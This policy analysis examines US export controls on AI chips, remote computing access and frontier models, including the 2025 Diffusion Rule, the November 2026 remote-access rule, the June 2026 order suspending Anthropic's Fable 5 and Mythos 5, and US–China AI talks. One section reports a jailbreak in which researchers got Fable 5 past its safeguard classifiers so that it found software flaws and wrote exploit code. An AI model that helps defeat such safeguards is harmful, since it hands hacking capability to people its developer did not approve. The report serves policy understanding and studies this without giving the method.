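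The rule divided the world into three tiers. Companies in 18 allied countries could buy unlimited quantities of chips. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that BIS judged the risk there to be low because these countries had measures against diversion and shared American security interests. In the most restricted tier, BIS would normally refuse applications to export to China and the other countries under arms embargo. All remaining countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil, were in the middle tier.

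Each country in the middle tier had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, the measure of computing power used in American chip rules. Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of 15,832, so the allowance equalled about 50,000 H100s. A government that made satisfactory security commitments to Washington could get up to twice as much. Any one customer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these small orders did not count towards the allowance.

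Large data centre companies could apply for a general authorisation instead. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get permission to build almost anywhere, but it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in those countries and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. A company from the middle tier could get permission to build up to a set size in specified places. Both kinds of company had to report to BIS and meet security standards for their buildings, networks and staff.

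The rule also placed the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies storing such weights abroad had to keep them under strict security. BIS exempted all open-weight models, as well as any closed model less capable than the best open one. The exemption for closed models fits a policy aimed at limiting spread, since controlling their weights would achieve little if anyone could download a more capable open model. The threshold was high enough that GPT-5 would fall below it, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI.

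Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule as harmful to American business, and the main American chip industry association complained that BIS had rushed it. The European Commission objected because only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 favoured countries. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted some of its limits tightened.

Fear of diversion explains the licences and the small-order limit fairly well, but not all the terms. Portugal and Switzerland had not been known as smuggling routes, yet both were in the middle tier. The 75% requirement applied even to companies that BIS trusted enough to approve. Keeping most chips among allies could limit the danger that a host government might seize a data centre or pressure its operator. It would also keep most of the world's AI computing under American influence, which the US government might want even if no chip ever reached China.

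### A year without a replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It objected that the rule was too complex and insulted friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. The earlier controls on China and most of the Middle East remained, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS also warned that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies might require a licence if the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

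The announcement left a gap that may have been accidental. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different section of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS said that it did in guidance dated 31 May 2026. By then a year had passed, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips had gone to such companies during that time. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

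The warning of May 2025 shows that the government was still worried about spread. Its delay in answering that question might suggest that the worry was not strong, but the delay may have had more to do with disagreement over what should replace the old rule.

### The Gulf states

While his administration was abandoning the Diffusion Rule, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The two governments also agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Press reports put the planned supply at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. At that maximum, each year's supply would be at least ten times the Diffusion Rule's default allowance for a whole country.

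In return, the UAE promised to protect the technology from diversion and to match its own data centres with investment in American ones. The investment promise was unrelated to diversion. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The company gave up working equipment to reassure Washington, which is good evidence that fear of spread affected the terms.

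Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain also announced large orders from Nvidia in May 2025. In November the Commerce Department approved up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for each of the two Gulf companies, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A B300 processor has a TPP of 54,000, so if each GB300 counts as one B300, each company could receive about 1.9 billion TPP. That is more than twice the default allowance the Diffusion Rule would have given either country. An approved Emirati or Saudi operator might also have obtained more than the default under that rule, but it would have had to apply under published standards. Saudi Arabia raised its general pledge to invest in the United States to almost $1 trillion during the same visit to Washington.

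The UAE's terms improved again in July 2026, when BIS moved it out of two restricted groups and into A:5, a group of favoured partners. Until then, according to Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), American rules had treated a close security partner "like a serious diversion risk". Only one of the reasons BIS gave, as listed by Baker McKenzie (2026), concerns diversion: the UAE's commitment to effective export controls. The others were its status as a major defence partner, its help in a recent American military operation and its close commercial ties with the United States.

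The UAE still did not get unrestricted trade in chips. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence unless every recipient and user is on an approved list. The list contains the Emirati government, eight American companies (including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI), G42, and G42's subsidiary Core42. G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies first. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced these terms, it also said that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment.

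Moving the company's headquarters would give American authorities more power over its managers and records, though it would not immediately make the company safer. It would also give the United States a larger share in the business. The deadline serves both purposes, so we cannot tell from it which mattered more.

### Promoting exports

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. The aim was to spread American technology before other countries came to depend on technology from America's adversaries. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government supports selected packages with diplomacy and finance. Suppliers still have to follow export controls.

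Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Its members agree in a non-binding declaration to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration does not allocate chips to members. Singapore signed it at the start and the UAE joined in January 2026, but both countries still faced a licence requirement that November. The export rules have therefore mattered more to chip buyers than the group has.

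### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect three days later. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It also closed two routes by which Chinese companies had obtained American computing power through third countries.

The first concern was smuggling. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS decides each application individually. It considers American security interests, how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely the country works with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A country can therefore improve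 its companies' chances by policing the trade better. The Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement. Their suppliers only have to file monthly reports on what they shipped, how much and to whom. So an Amazon data centre in Johor can receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there would need one.

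The other route was remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Much of this capacity served Chinese customers, who could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere outside the United States will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo.

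The supplier must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. A data centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites, or by selling to an intermediary that trains a model for a Chinese company. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media, provided that they generate nothing new.

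American data centre companies have no exemption from the remote access limit when they operate abroad, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. A Chinese company could still rent chips located in the United States, because chips that never leave the country have not been exported. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. The bureau had told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill.

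BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. That rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS reads this to include chips in a third country if a Chinese company uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that broke the requirement to come forward. Many of these companies presumably thought they were obeying the law.

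Manufacturers also now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips designed by other companies, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Designers from most of the world, including Israel, do not qualify for authorised status by nationality and must apply individually for approval. An Israeli company may therefore need American permission for a chip it designed itself.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

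TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform, in trillions per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the limit by this figure gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

so about 750 H100s fit under the limit, and the 758th exceeds it. The limit allows 94 ordinary servers with eight chips each. Only 222 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips fit under it, enough to fill three large racks.

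A Chinese company could still do a lot with this. With 757 rented H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed, it could perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, it could complete a training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months, or one the size of GPT-5's in about seven years. If it used the chips to serve customers instead, it could supply roughly 15 million people with the 20,000 tokens a day assumed in the earlier example.

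The limit therefore restricts frontier training much more than everyday use. A company could also rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected data centres to serve more customers, but it couldn't easily combine them for one training run, because sites that share a workload count as linked. These features suit the stated purpose of keeping China from training advanced models on American chips, and would make less sense if the purpose were to keep every useful chip from Chinese customers.

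### How the affected countries responded

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered more inspection, saying his government could help American officials check how companies there used their chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Within days, the two governments agreed to work on arrangements for trusted users to keep their access. Singapore's digital minister said the country was seeking such access for legitimate companies.

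Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply. The previous week, he had said that they would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Indonesia said it would review the rule's effects and was open to technical talks, CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* reports. These governments had little reason to defy Washington, since the data centres they were trying to attract depend on American chips.

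China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, and its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation (The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*). Liu Han-Wei, a law professor in Singapore, said in CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* that the rule would probably strengthen China's resolve to make its own chips.

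The countries on the list and the main limits had not changed by the beginning of December. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence by mid-February to continue doing so.

### How many chips have reached China?

In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports and other public evidence, little of which gives volumes that anyone can check. If the chips were all H100s, the middle estimate is about 185 times the new limit for a single data centre, and the lowest is about 13 times the limit.

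Court cases reveal more about how smugglers work than about how much they smuggle. In one case, according to News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), American prosecutors allege that smugglers used hairdryers to remove serial-number labels from real servers, stuck the labels on dummies, and sent the real servers to China. An inspector who only compared labels with the paperwork would have found nothing wrong. Court cases give only a lower bound on smuggling, and a rise in their number may reflect better policing rather than more smuggling.

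Trade figures can also exaggerate diversion. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the 2025 figures, but only 1% of the chips were used there. According to Wong, most of these chips never enter Singapore, because companies process the sale there and ship the goods straight to another country. Such a sale is legal if the final buyer is allowed to have the chips, so the gap indicates how many shipments need checking rather than how many were diverted.

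Rented computing power is even harder to measure as a share of China's total. A count by location assigns a Malaysian data centre to Malaysia even if ByteDance uses all of it, while a count by owner assigns it to the company that bought the chips. Only customer records would show how much of it Chinese developers use. Rental contracts also change, so a Chinese company may use the chips one month and a Japanese company the next. Chip imports into Southeast Asia have grown rapidly, which suggests that the share is significant, but some of those chips serve local or American customers and others may have been smuggled onwards. American suppliers now have to collect customer information that could support a proper estimate.

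### Does the risk or the operator's nationality set the terms?

Under the rules in force in December 2026, two companies in the same city can receive very different terms. The review standards in the table are based on descriptions of BIS's rule in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and the National Law Review.

| Recipient of advanced chips | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|---|
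| American company in Singapore | No, if the supplier files monthly reports | |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Yes | Case by case |
| G42 in the UAE | No, but after 6 April 2027 only if it has become American | |
| Emirati company not on the approved list | Yes | Approval presumed |
| Any company's data centre abroad that provides over 12 million TPP to Chinese customers | Yes | Case by case |
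| Company in China that wants the best chips | Yes | Refusal presumed |

The stated reason for the November rule is clear, and its terms would reduce diversion and remote access if companies kept to them. It is less clear whether the terms match the estimated risk. Southeast Asia does seem to be the main route for diversion. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*) that most reported cases over the past two years had passed through the region. But Washington has not publicly explained why it chose each of the four Southeast Asian countries, and the cases there do not explain why Brazil is on the list.

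BIS presumes approval for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which have long included Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, but gives Singapore only a case-by-case review, even though Singapore investigates smuggling and has let American officials inspect companies. That may be reasonable if far more chips pass through Singapore, since even a small share of a large volume can be many chips. BIS has not published the figures needed to check this.

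The timing suggests that publicity prompted the new rule as much as new information did. Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025, and American officials inspected Megaspeed's site that June. The rule came 17 months later, within days of a scandal over the company that led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. The June inspection may have found nothing alarming, in which case officials had good reason to wait. Otherwise, they knew of the risk long before they changed the terms.

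There is a plausible security argument for exempting American companies. BIS can demand their records, fine them and prosecute their managers without another government's help, and a company like Microsoft has far more to lose from a smuggling case than a small trader does. Nationality is therefore a rough measure of how easily Washington can enforce its rules, but it is a poor measure of past conduct, because a Malaysian company with a spotless record needs a licence and a new American company does not. The exemption also steers customers in Southeast Asia towards American cloud companies, which Washington would welcome even if it stopped no smuggling.

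The remote access limit has no such commercial bias abroad, since it applies to American and Malaysian operators alike and depends on how much computing power Chinese customers get. Of all the terms for third countries, it fits the fear of onward spread best. The first decisions on existing data centres will show whether BIS applies the limit evenly. If an American and a Malaysian operator in Johor serve the same Chinese customer and only the American one gets a licence, it will be hard to explain the decision by fear of diversion.

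## Who may use the strongest models, and on what conditions?

With an Anthropic account, a foreign company can use a finished model instead of obtaining American chips and building its own. For years the US government restricted foreign access to the chips but mostly let American developers choose who could use their models, until June 2026, when it intervened in that choice.

### Invitations to Mythos Preview

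In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic thought this ability made the model too risky to distribute widely. The company let selected organisations use the model over a network so they could repair their software before criminals had a comparable tool. Members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Anthropic said in April that the model had already found thousands of flaws (NDTV Profit, 2026).

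Anthropic gave American organisations access to Mythos first, although the hackers it said it feared threaten a British bank with decades-old software as much as an American one. In mid-May, several US banks had access while Anthropic was still planning to extend it to British and European banks, according to The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026).

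The US government already had some say in who got access next. On 12 May, a month before Washington put any formal control on Anthropic's model, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister that her government and Japanese companies would get access within two weeks, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Jiji's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* lists Japan's government and several Japanese financial institutions among them. That brought the total to about 200, so only about 50 must have had access before.

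President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary procedure for future models. A developer could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials which "trusted partners" would get early access, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking, and an older model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so a user who found a small gap in them would probably reach only harmless material.

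On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to News Times (2026). He did cite rules on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control to target specific AI models. The control on model weights announced in January 2025, which the government never enforced, would have covered a whole class of models.

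Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who was a foreign national, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The concern seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow, the flaws were minor, and officials had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

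Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, everything in Amazon's report that the order denied to foreigners was also available to them from a Chinese company.

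The government's side gave a different account of what led to the order. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it minor and refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports another possible reason. One unnamed person told him the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic, which prohibits use of its products from within China, said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

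Six days after the order, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the evidence. In their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), they asked whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before it acted. The answers would help show how large officials thought the risk was. In a partial answer to Congress in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the order rested on an evaluation of the "risks of the dissemination of the model" and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did such assessments, but he gave no results.

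### When is an answer an export?

American rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, for example, the law treats this as an export to India. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

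The rule is fairly easy to apply to Anthropic's own staff, some of whom may work directly with the model weights. It is harder to apply to customers, who never see the weights or the code. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such access is a "release". In 2016 BIS wrote that potential access alone does not release a technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

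The government could reply that the risk of distillation makes access to a model equivalent to its release. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet BIS excludes object code from its definition of deemed exports. The possibility of slow copying has therefore not been enough in the past to make access count as release.

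The legal basis was also odd because the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order covered Canadians and Japanese too. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

Even with a clear legal basis, a nationality rule is hard to apply to a hosted service. Anthropic can see a customer's account, means of payment and network address, but none of these establishes citizenship. Using the address to guess a customer's location would let in a French citizen in Boston and shut out an American in Paris. Business use makes this harder, because a company may build Claude into its own software and send requests from thousands of staff and customers through one connection. Mondaq notes that automated agents can also pass requests to a model without anyone logging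 in. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, predicted that users would have to prove their citizenship. Anthropic said the model was available to hundreds of millions of people, and the order took effect immediately.

### How access returned

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This made the order much easier to follow, because the government had decided which employers to trust and Anthropic no longer had to establish each user's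 nationality.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and report them
- work with the government on how it releases this and later models
- disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos

Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

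Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended existing work. Still, Anthropic accepted a fair number of obligations to get the order withdrawn, even though it had called the order a misunderstanding.

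| From | Users in the United States | Users in allied countries |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Neither model, because Anthropic had shut both down | Neither model |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 for approved organisations | Neither model |
| 1 July | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for approved organisations | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 still under discussion |

The order named only the two new models. Foreign members of Glasswing could presumably have kept using the April preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. But they lost the upgrade, which some American members had from 26 June.

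In late June, at the US government's request but not under an order, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure. After June, a developer that skipped the procedure risked a sudden shutdown.

### What allies asked for and what they got

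Britain asked for an exemption first. Its prime minister, Keir Starmer, lobbied for one the weekend after the order, and a source told the press that there was "zero chance". An American official called an exemption even for a G7 country "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). That objection makes sense if the danger was a jailbreak, because the same jailbreak would work from London. Officials also indicated that any relaxation would probably apply worldwide, as City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports. The relaxation for Fable 5 did apply worldwide.

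The European Union discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with American officials, but the US government had made no commitments by 22 June, according to Chandler's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026).

Other leaders concluded that they needed alternatives. Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, report that the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a tool for the civil service based on models from the Paris company Mistral. He said France could not depend on partners that could cut off its access. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on one supplier. The Canadian developer Cohere reported a "huge" number of enquiries, and the head of the French company Dataiku called the ban a "fantastic moment" for Europe.

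Some of these people sell the alternatives. The EU had also launched its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology in early June, before the order, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The order gave the plan's supporters a real case to cite instead of a hypothetical one. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the order also worked against Washington's own programme to spread American AI abroad.

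Allied access to the restricted models has since improved unevenly. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, but not to ENISA. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, reportedly could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Neither report establishes whether the US government had any part in Anthropic's decision.

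OpenAI has been more forthcoming. The public version of its GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refuses advanced hacking requests, while approved defenders can get less restricted models through a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak works much like Glasswing, and a company again runs it. In November OpenAI announced that NATO's communications agency was using its cybersecurity models. Yeni Safak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month in this work, far more than a trial would need. OpenAI also has partnerships with ENISA and the national cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine uses its tools to protect civilian infrastructure.

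All of these arrangements can continue only if the company wants them to and Washington allows it. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said that the United States should not have withheld Mythos from its closest intelligence partners and that Australia should get priority access to the best American models (Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*). Such priority access would give a few allies a claim on future models, which none of them had in June.

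### Distillation

The warning three US agencies published in September helps developers recognise false accounts, but does not change what the six Chinese companies it names may buy.

BIS could have gone further by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to its blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods. Anthropic accused the three companies in late February, but as of mid-July BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 according to a think tank cited by S&P Global. Officials may have had diplomatic reasons to wait, or they may have doubted that a listing would help, since the companies were already using accounts they weren't entitled to.

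Whether or not anyone intended it, the June order was briefly the strongest measure any government has taken against distillation, because nobody could collect answers from Fable 5 while it was offline. A licence requirement by itself would have been much less effective, since a distiller who opens accounts under false names can also claim to be American. To prevent that, Anthropic would have had to check documents for every customer, including those who reach its models through other companies. But the order left Anthropic's older models online, and a distiller could learn a lot from those.

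### Limits on Chinese models

Some American politicians also want to restrict the use of foreign models in the United States. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. Two bills in Congress would go further. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, introduced in January 2025, would prohibit all imports of Chinese AI technology. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that June, would bar federal agencies from using models made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The defence policy law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems.

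In November 2026, private companies could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face, an American site. Import bans on open weights would be hard to enforce for the same reasons that encryption was hard to contain. They would also do little to stop the spread of American capability, because people in China would still have the models. Supporters of a ban worry less about spread than about data reaching China through DeepSeek's app, hidden faults in the models, and dependence on a rival. A company can mostly avoid the first problem by running the weights on its own servers. A ban would affect spread in one way, by reducing the income of companies that distil American models.

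China has its own export rules for AI. In 2020 it began requiring export licences for several AI technologies, including algorithms that recommend content to individual users, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok. In March 2025 the American press reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports to keep them from travelling abroad. But the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that the authorities were still letting a leading developer publish the weights of its best model in November 2026.

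Beijing therefore seems to guard people and know-how more closely than finished models. That may be sensible while Chinese developers are behind, because published weights win users abroad and the Americans, who have better closed models, have less to learn from them. If a Chinese model took the lead, China would give up much more by publishing its weights, and nobody outside the government knows whether the policy would continue.

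### A flaw, or fear of spread?

The timing of the June order suggests that the flaw prompted it. Lutnick acted three days after the models came out, once officials had heard about Amazon's findings, and withdrew the order after Anthropic blocked the method. A general fear that foreigners would obtain a powerful model would not have gone away in 18 days.

The wording suggests that officials feared the capability would spread. The order restricted only foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Lutnick wrote of "diversion risks" and Kessler of dissemination. But the wording may reflect the law more than what officials feared. Congress has given the Commerce Department power over exports, and no agency has a general power to recall an unsafe AI model. An official who wanted Fable 5 offline quickly would have had to describe the problem as foreign access, whatever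 he thought it was.

The two explanations also overlap. Anthropic had released a model to the public without its hacking ability, and a serious jailbreak would have given that ability to people Anthropic had not chosen. A specific flaw can therefore raise the estimated risk of spread, much as the Megaspeed scandal did for chips. But there is no evidence that this flaw raised it by much. Anthropic's tests suggest that it did not, and the government has published no tests of its own.

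Suspicion of a China-linked group would be a stronger reason to fear spread, but it rests on one anonymous source. It also doesn't fit well with how the episode ended, since a better classifier on Fable 5 would do nothing about a group that already had access to Mythos. A third possibility is that the order was really about Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. Fortune (2026) raises this possibility, and Sacks denied it. The request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 is some evidence against it, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

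The order of 12 June treated allies such as Britain the same as rivals such as China. In practice, allies got better terms than rivals before and after the order, since Anthropic invited Japanese banks into Glasswing and refuses customers in China. But allies got worse terms than American organisations throughout, and their advantage over rivals was not secure. The Japanese government got access to Mythos Preview on 2 June, and ten days later Anthropic needed a licence to give that government the successor model.

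## What have the United States and China agreed, and was spread the reason?

In 2026 America's allies asked Washington for access to American models. China has mainly asked for looser chip controls, a subject the United States has kept out of the two governments' recent talks about AI. The talks began in 2024 and have produced two understandings about human control of military force, a dialogue, and a planned channel for reporting incidents. When the talks resumed in May 2026, the American treasury secretary said their purpose was to keep models or their weights from others, but none of these measures obliges either government to do so.

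### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the dangers of AI. The officials met behind closed doors in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments gave very different accounts of the meeting. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, by Keaten and Chan, reports that the US National Security Council called the exchange on safety "candid and constructive" and said American envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others. Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over its "restrictions and pressure".

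Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The only participant the newspaper names is Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, so the account may be mostly American. But it matches what Beijing said at the time.

Participants and officials disagree about what the Chinese reaction meant. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese leaders were less interested than Americans in building AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, so they found talk of losing control of it abstract. Remler doubts this, because Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and some were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, and that its professed lack of interest is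 not a strategy. The disagreement matters for any joint effort against spread because, in Coe and Vaynman's account, superpowers collude only when both fear what third parties might do with a weapon. A government that found the danger abstract would have little reason to help.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. It was also easy to agree on, since neither country gave up or received any capability, and the promise concerned only how each would use weapons it already had. The two countries feared a war that nobody had decided to start. Their agreement did not address the spread of powerful models to others, such as criminal groups.

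Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the team favoured a more hands-off approach to AI and showed little interest.

### Beijing, May 2026

That changed within weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions, before President Trump's visit to Beijing, about an emergency channel. In April, the White House science office had also accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though its memo did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this.

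On 14 May, during the summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the clearest statement that spread was the reason for talking. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as Avcioglu (2026) reports. According to AsiaOne, officials had warned that criminals or terrorists might use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. Bessent's department was already working with the 11 largest American banks to repair their software, so he had a practical reason to worry about others getting such a model.

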